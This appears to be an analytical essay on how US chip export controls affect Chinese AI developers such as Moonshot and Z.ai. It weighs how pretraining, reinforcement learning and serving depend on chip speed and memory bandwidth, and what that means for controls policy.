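Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if the company loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then be released in about mid-2027. Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, according to two unnamed sources. One of them said Z.ai now hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new US rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

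The forecast for Moonshot fits a simple calculation. If the supply of computing power alone sets the pace of releases, and a share *s* of that supply is abroad, losing it changes the interval to:

new interval = 6 months ÷ (1 − s)

A forecast interval of 12 months between releases means that half of Moonshot's computing power for development is abroad, and a longer one means that more than half is. The calculation is the same whether the company uses that power for pretraining, reinforcement learning or experiments, so the forecast does not show which workload depends most on foreign data centres.

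Z.ai appears to need foreign chips too. It has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips, but a source expects a rule about overseas computing to delay GLM-5.5, so Z.ai presumably relies on chips abroad for some of the model's training.

On November 23, Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. GLM-5.5 is to have about 3 trillion. The release gives some support to the view that pretraining suffers most, because a developer short of chips for a new large model can still improve one that it has already pretrained. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If so, the delay to GLM-5.5 may set Z.ai back less than the difference in size suggests. But Z.ai could also have released GLM-5.4 because GLM-5.5's post-training was late, in which case the release is weak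 evidence about pretraining.

Other companies are having trouble with cloud services as well as new models. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow. Alibaba expects its cloud business, which rents out computing power and serves models to customers, to grow more slowly over the coming year and not regain its earlier pace until 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, attributes both the late models and the slower cloud expansion to US chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). If that is right, the chip shortage is already limiting deployment, which, based on the hardware analysis, should suffer less than the development of new models.

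### Distillation, smuggling and pressure from Beijing

Another possible cause of these delays, besides US chip controls, is that OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for other developers to train on their models' answers. A source told Reuters that these safeguards partly caused GLM-5.5's delay, and a person familiar with Moonshot said they had slowed that company too. Moonshot has since begun training on answers from Google's and Meta's models.

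Judging by the timing, the safeguards seem to have delayed GLM-5.5 more than the remote-access rule did. The rule took effect on November 19, in the month the model was due, and has a grace period for existing customers. It can hardly have caused much of the delay so far, though it could add to it in 2027. Older chip controls may have contributed, since Z.ai might have finished sooner with more or better accelerators.

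The disputed distillation was large-scale. In September, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, about 29 times the number of texts that DeepSeek used to fine-tune its six R1 students. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. These are accusations from a competitor and a government official.

In Alibaba's comparison, reinforcement learning took about ten times as many GPU-hours as distillation. A developer that can no longer copy a strong model's reasoning needs more chips for post-training, and could face a similar increase. Safeguards against copying and chip controls therefore reinforce each other, and some of the delay that people attribute to scarce chips may come from reasoning training rather than pretraining.

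Smuggling makes the controls look weaker than they would be if everyone obeyed them. SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of banned chips have reached China. A strong Chinese model is poor evidence that H20s or Ascend chips are good enough for pretraining if the developer might have trained it on Blackwells. Bloomberg put the rent for smuggled chips in the Qingyang documents at about 4.5 times the going US rate. A developer that pays that much must expect a large advantage over the chips it can buy legally, though the advantage could be in serving or reinforcement learning as well as in pretraining.

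Beijing, however, pushes companies toward domestic chips. Officials encouraged DeepSeek to train on Ascend, and insideHPC also mentions reports that the authorities were asking companies to justify using American GPUs. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) says Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as US export controls. Politics as well as performance may therefore explain why a Chinese company serves a model on Ascend chips. A decision to keep training on NVIDIA chips is stronger evidence about performance, because it goes against that pressure. If the unnamed sources are right about R2, DeepSeek made that decision only after trying Ascend. China Telecom, which is state-owned, may have had political reasons to pretrain on Ascend even if NVIDIA chips would have been faster.

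The chip shortage also makes it hard to isolate the effect of chip quality. DeepSeek expected V4-Pro's price to fall when Ascend 950s arrived in large numbers, but it would then have newer chips as well as more of them. When a company is short of all kinds of chips, serving and training compete for the same hardware, so heavy use of one model can delay the next.

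## Whether a cutoff would slow pretraining more than reasoning training and use

The claim that a leading-edge cutoff would mainly slow pretraining rests on five premises:

1. Pretraining needs the arithmetic speed that weaker chips lack.
2. Rollouts and serving need the memory bandwidth that weaker chips keep.
3. Rollouts and serving make up most of the work of training and using reasoning models.
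4. Developers can keep improving their models without pretraining new ones.
5. Developers can still get enough weaker chips.

Pretraining is slower on weak chips. At equal utilization, a run like DeepSeek-V3's would need 6.7 times as many chip-hours on H20s as on H800s. Rollouts and serving slow down less in some cases, but the H20 loses its advantage on long prompts, on tasks with many turns and on models with DeepSeek's latent attention.

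### How developers divide their compute

When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Reinforcement learning still added little compute when DeepSeek made R1. Training R1 and its predecessor, R1-Zero, took about 142,000 H800-hours, or 5% of the 2.66 million DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3.

Reflection AI's Beam, by contrast, used much more chip time for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The company ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, which comes to 7.1 million chip-hours if all of them worked throughout. Beam's pretraining would take about 750,000 chip-hours at the speed NVIDIA measured for DeepSeek-V3 on the same chip. On these figures, reinforcement learning took roughly nine times as much chip time as pretraining, or nearly five times if pretraining ran at half NVIDIA's speed.

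Not all of that reinforcement learning time would suit weaker chips. Alibaba's Qoder run used five GPUs to generate rollouts for every one that updated the model. If Reflection AI divided its chips the same way, rollouts took 5.9 million chip-hours and updates took 1.2 million. The updates alone would have taken more chip time than pretraining, and H20s are slow at both.

A company's total spending also includes serving models and a lot of research. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, plus $1 billion on research compute spread over several years. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models, including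 their post-training.

Including the $1.8 billion for inference, roughly 7% of the total went to final training runs, 26% to serving and two-thirds to other research and development. That last category covers experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Generating synthetic data resembles serving, but small pretraining experiments need arithmetic speed. Depending on the mix, 26% to 93% of the total could have been work that suits weaker chips.

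The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 22.6% of research and development compute at MiniMax, which spent $141 million, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million. These are shares of spending, and a dollar buys more arithmetic in some jobs than in others. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak arithmetic rate (its MFU), but that reinforcement learning achieves only 5–20%.

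Because final runs use a small share of compute, a developer with a few strong chips could respond to a cutoff by reserving them for its final run and doing everything else on weaker ones. But experiments would run more slowly on the weaker chips, which would delay the decisions that the final run depends on. Experiments do fit on small clusters, though, where slow links and chip failures matter less.

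Figures for 2026 are much less informative because they don't separate training from serving. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

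Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate compute. Anthropic reported one such figure, that safety research took 6% of its research and development compute in a week in July 2026 (Park, 2026, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*). The division between pretraining, reinforcement learning, other experiments and serving remains unknown. Beam is good evidence that rollouts can dominate the training of one model, but there is no comparable evidence for a leading company's whole budget.

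### Progress on an existing base model

A base model is what a developer has after pretraining and before post-training. AI companies track its quality with pretraining loss, often given as log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(average of the log of the probability the model gave to each actual next token)

A lower value means better predictions. If the logarithms are natural, a value of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token, and 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

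OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Comparing loss with a model's abilities therefore gives a rough idea of how far post-training can go without a better base model. The next table uses Kaplan's figures as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is Anthropic's index of general capability.

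| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 gained 15.5 and 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, which had a better base model but no comparable reasoning training, gained only 10. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and then 140 at nearly the same loss.

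Other evidence from this period also suggests that much of the progress came from post-training. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. This speed-up roughly coincided with the appearance of reasoning models. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's figures that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training.

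Reinforcement learning on a fixed base model gets harder as it goes on. OpenAI said it used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, and the index rose by 6.5 points. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this pattern in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

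score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

Here *C* is the compute spent so far, *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, a developer at the halfway point can reach 91% of the possible gain with ten times as much compute, and 99% with a hundred times as much. After that, more rollouts on the same tasks add very little.

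A stronger base model raises the ceiling on the performance that reinforcement learning can reach. In the same experiments, a larger mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer limited to an old base model would therefore need more rollouts for the same gain, and its model would stop improving at a lower level of performance. The developer could still raise the ceiling somewhat with a better training method or new kinds of task.

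Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at each problem, but the base models solved more problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made models more likely to find answers they could already reach. But those training runs were tiny compared with Beam's, so they may be poor evidence of what four weeks on 10,500 chips can do.

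Pretraining has also become important again in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), log-perplexity was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing OpenAI's major mathematics results. That improvement would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

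*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model showed a large fall in loss and a jump in capability over the company's best public model. Pachocki argues that most other techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that further pretraining still improves models. A developer that had kept using its 2025 base models would have missed these gains.

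The size of the acceleration is less certain than its direction. OpenAI measured loss on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some improvement in pretraining before 2026.

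Better base models have not always required enormous runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed that amount. At DeepSeek's utilization, 100,000 H800s or H200s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 34 days.

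Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. If that is right, a developer with a large stock of Hopper chips can pretrain better base models without new hardware, as long as it knows the better methods. But finding those methods takes experiments, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

A developer could also start from a base model that someone else has released. Somala argued in 2025 that open models help China overcome its disadvantage in pretraining. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. But Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot make many of the strongest open models, so a cutoff that slowed their pretraining would reduce the supply of new open models.

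### If weaker chips stay on sale

The claim that a cutoff would slow pretraining more than reasoning training and use is most plausible when a developer can keep buying weaker chips, as Chinese companies could with H20s until April 2025. The next table shows how many H20-hours it takes to replace one H800-hour in different jobs.

| Work | H20-hours per H800-hour |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, at equal utilization | 6.7 |
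| Reinforcement learning, calculated from the speed of each stage | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, from complete training runs | about 5 |
| Decode, small model with grouped-query attention | 1.05 |
| Decode, DeepSeek-R1 (compared with an H100) | 3.9 |

The calculated figure for reinforcement learning assumes that rollouts take five-sixths of the chip time and uses the stage speeds that Yan and colleagues measured. The figure from complete runs also comes from their work, in which an H20 cluster trained about half as fast as an H800 cluster of equal cost.

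A developer with only H20s would lose almost as much speed in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. One that kept some H800s for weight updates would lose far less speed in reinforcement learning, and could even save money by generating rollouts on H20s. The claim that a cutoff would slow pretraining more than reasoning training and use holds best for a company that already has strong chips and can add weaker ones.

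Compared with competitors that have the newest hardware, a company limited to H20s could be as far behind in serving models like DeepSeek-R1 as in pretraining. In serving tests of DeepSeek-R1, a GB200 with FP4 experts generated 19 times as many tokens as an H20 at Ant Group's best rate, although Ant's longer prompts account for some of the gap. In BF16 arithmetic, a GB300 is 17 times as fast as an H20. The company could do better in serving with a model whose attention suits the H20.

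Using many weak chips can also make up for some of the lost arithmetic speed. IFP reported in April 2025 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. At DeepSeek's utilization, that many chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 17 days, or in 52 days if each company used a third of them for its own run. Clusters of that size would have frequent failures and heavy traffic between chips, so real runs would take longer. Still, a company with enough H20s could pretrain at a scale close to the 2026 frontier.

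### If no new chips arrive

After a complete cutoff, developers would still have their existing chips, which can pretrain models at today's scale. A company with 100,000 GB300s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine days at NVIDIA's measured speed. According to McGuire, the compute used for frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. After two more years at that rate, the run would take 166 days on the same chips. The company could keep up with that trend for about two years, but pretraining would leave less and less chip time for other work.

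Demand for reasoning training and use is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them. If no new chips arrive, some users will have to wait, pay more or accept smaller models. Reinforcement learning would compete with those users for chips. DeepSeek has already rationed access to V4-Pro by charging a high price.

Serving might therefore slow before pretraining does, contrary to the claim. Which slows first depends partly on what managers choose to protect. Serving brings in revenue, so a company short of cash might postpone a pretraining run to keep its customers. A company that expects a better model to win customers might instead limit serving to continue pretraining.

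The biggest developers could try to rent chips from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other companies were presumably using most of the rest, so moving it to the leading labs would shift the shortage to those companies. A Chinese company facing its own cutoff would also need permission to use chips abroad. Without those chips, Moonshot's releases could slow to one a year or fewer.

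Over several years, both pretraining and serving would suffer as chips failed, and pretraining would probably suffer more because it tolerates failures less well.

### If new chips come only from older factories

A developer that depends on older factories has fewer chips as well as weaker ones. IFP estimated in 2025 that Huawei had enough stockpiled parts for only about one million Ascend 910Cs. Even in McGuire's high case for Huawei, the total computing power of the chips it produces falls from 4% of NVIDIA's in 2026 to 2% in 2027, and a hundredfold increase in its production by 2027 would still leave it below half of NVIDIA's total. With so few chips, pretraining, reasoning training and use all have to share the same hardware.

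Which workload a cutoff would slow most depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory. If the factories can get enough of it to make chips like the H20, a cutoff would slow pretraining more than reasoning training and use, for the same reasons as when weaker chips stay on sale. If memory is the scarce part, as it was for Huawei in 2025, the factories would make fewer chips or chips with less bandwidth. Lower bandwidth slows rollouts and serving more than pretraining.

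### What to control

IFP and Somala concluded from the growth of reasoning models that the US should restrict chips' memory bandwidth as well as their arithmetic speed. Somala argued that inference is needed for research as well as for serving users, because AI agents use it to design and run experiments. More inference chips could therefore speed up research, and better models could then generate better training data for their successors.

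IFP proposed two possible rules. One would cover any data-centre AI chip sold with high-bandwidth memory that already needs a licence when sold alone. The other would add a bandwidth limit to the existing limits on TPP and performance density, which officials could adjust as chips improved. The January 2026 licensing policy includes a bandwidth limit, but it is high enough that chips much better at decode than the H20 can qualify.

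Critics can object that bandwidth is a poor measure of a chip's usefulness. An H800 has less bandwidth than an H20-3e but is much faster on models that use DeepSeek's latent attention, so IFP's claim of a 20% lead for the H20 doesn't hold for those models. A defender of the controls can answer that a company with many H20s can adapt its models to them, as Meng and Pan did with a DeepSeek model.

Somala also warned that controls on inference chips take longer to have an effect, because old chips remain useful for serving long after they are too slow for training. The newest racks have since cut the cost per token so much that old chips can be hard to run profitably beside them. But this weakens Somala's point less for a Chinese company that can't buy those racks, because it may still get good use out of its H20s.

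Somala also argued that software could cancel out the hardware gap. If China had a fifteenth as much hardware as the US but could run models 30 times as efficiently, it could do twice as much inference. The 30-fold figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1, but DeepSeek published most of its methods, so American developers can also use them, on better chips.

Supporters of H20 sales thought the chip was too weak to matter. In July 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it only NVIDIA's fourth-best chip and said that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. NVIDIA likewise argued that leaving the market would help Huawei. The H20 was far behind in arithmetic, and later serving tests on DeepSeek-R1 supported the view that it lagged in inference too. IFP replied that 1.3 million chips could do a lot of work even if each one was slow.

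Some evidence supports the argument that selling American chips to China keeps it dependent on them. DeepSeek's published code still uses NVIDIA's programming platform, and the company reportedly went back to NVIDIA chips after its Ascend run failed. A developer that buys only Huawei chips has more reason to make Huawei's software work. But IFP argued in December 2025 that Chinese factories could not meet demand, so American chips would add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's. It also expected Beijing to keep creating demand for Chinese chips through purchasing rules. Beijing went further, banning the H20 and holding up imports of the H200, so American sales could do little to make China dependent.

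IFP and NVIDIA also disagreed, in effect, about which buyers would go without chips. IFP pointed out that NVIDIA could sell everything it made, so each H20 for China used factory capacity that could have supplied an American buyer. The January 2026 policy addresses this objection for the H200, at least on paper, by requiring exporters to show that sales to China won't delay US orders.

McGuire regards total computing power as the best single measure of a country's ability to produce AI hardware. IFP also gave it more weight in December 2025. It estimated that an H200 delivers 70% as much FP8 training performance per dollar as a B300, and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Chinese companies using H200s could therefore match an American training cluster by paying about 50% more. Without exports or smuggling, IFP expected the US to acquire 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China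 in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would have cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

Chip type still affects how much work a given total can do. IFP calculated that H200 clusters would fall to 20% of the B300's training performance per dollar if American companies learned to train in FP4. It also expected Blackwell chips to be at most five times as cost-effective as H200s for inference. SemiAnalysis later found that running DeepSeek-R1 on an H100 cost at least seven times as much per token as running it on a GB200 rack. The H200's extra bandwidth would narrow that gap but not close it.

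A single total also hides differences between workloads. The 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered have as much arithmetic speed as about 195,000 H800s, but as much memory bandwidth as 1.55 million. A regulator who counted only arithmetic would treat the order as a moderate addition to China's pretraining capacity and miss most of what it could add to decode. Counting only bandwidth would underestimate what H800s could add to pretraining, because each has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed.
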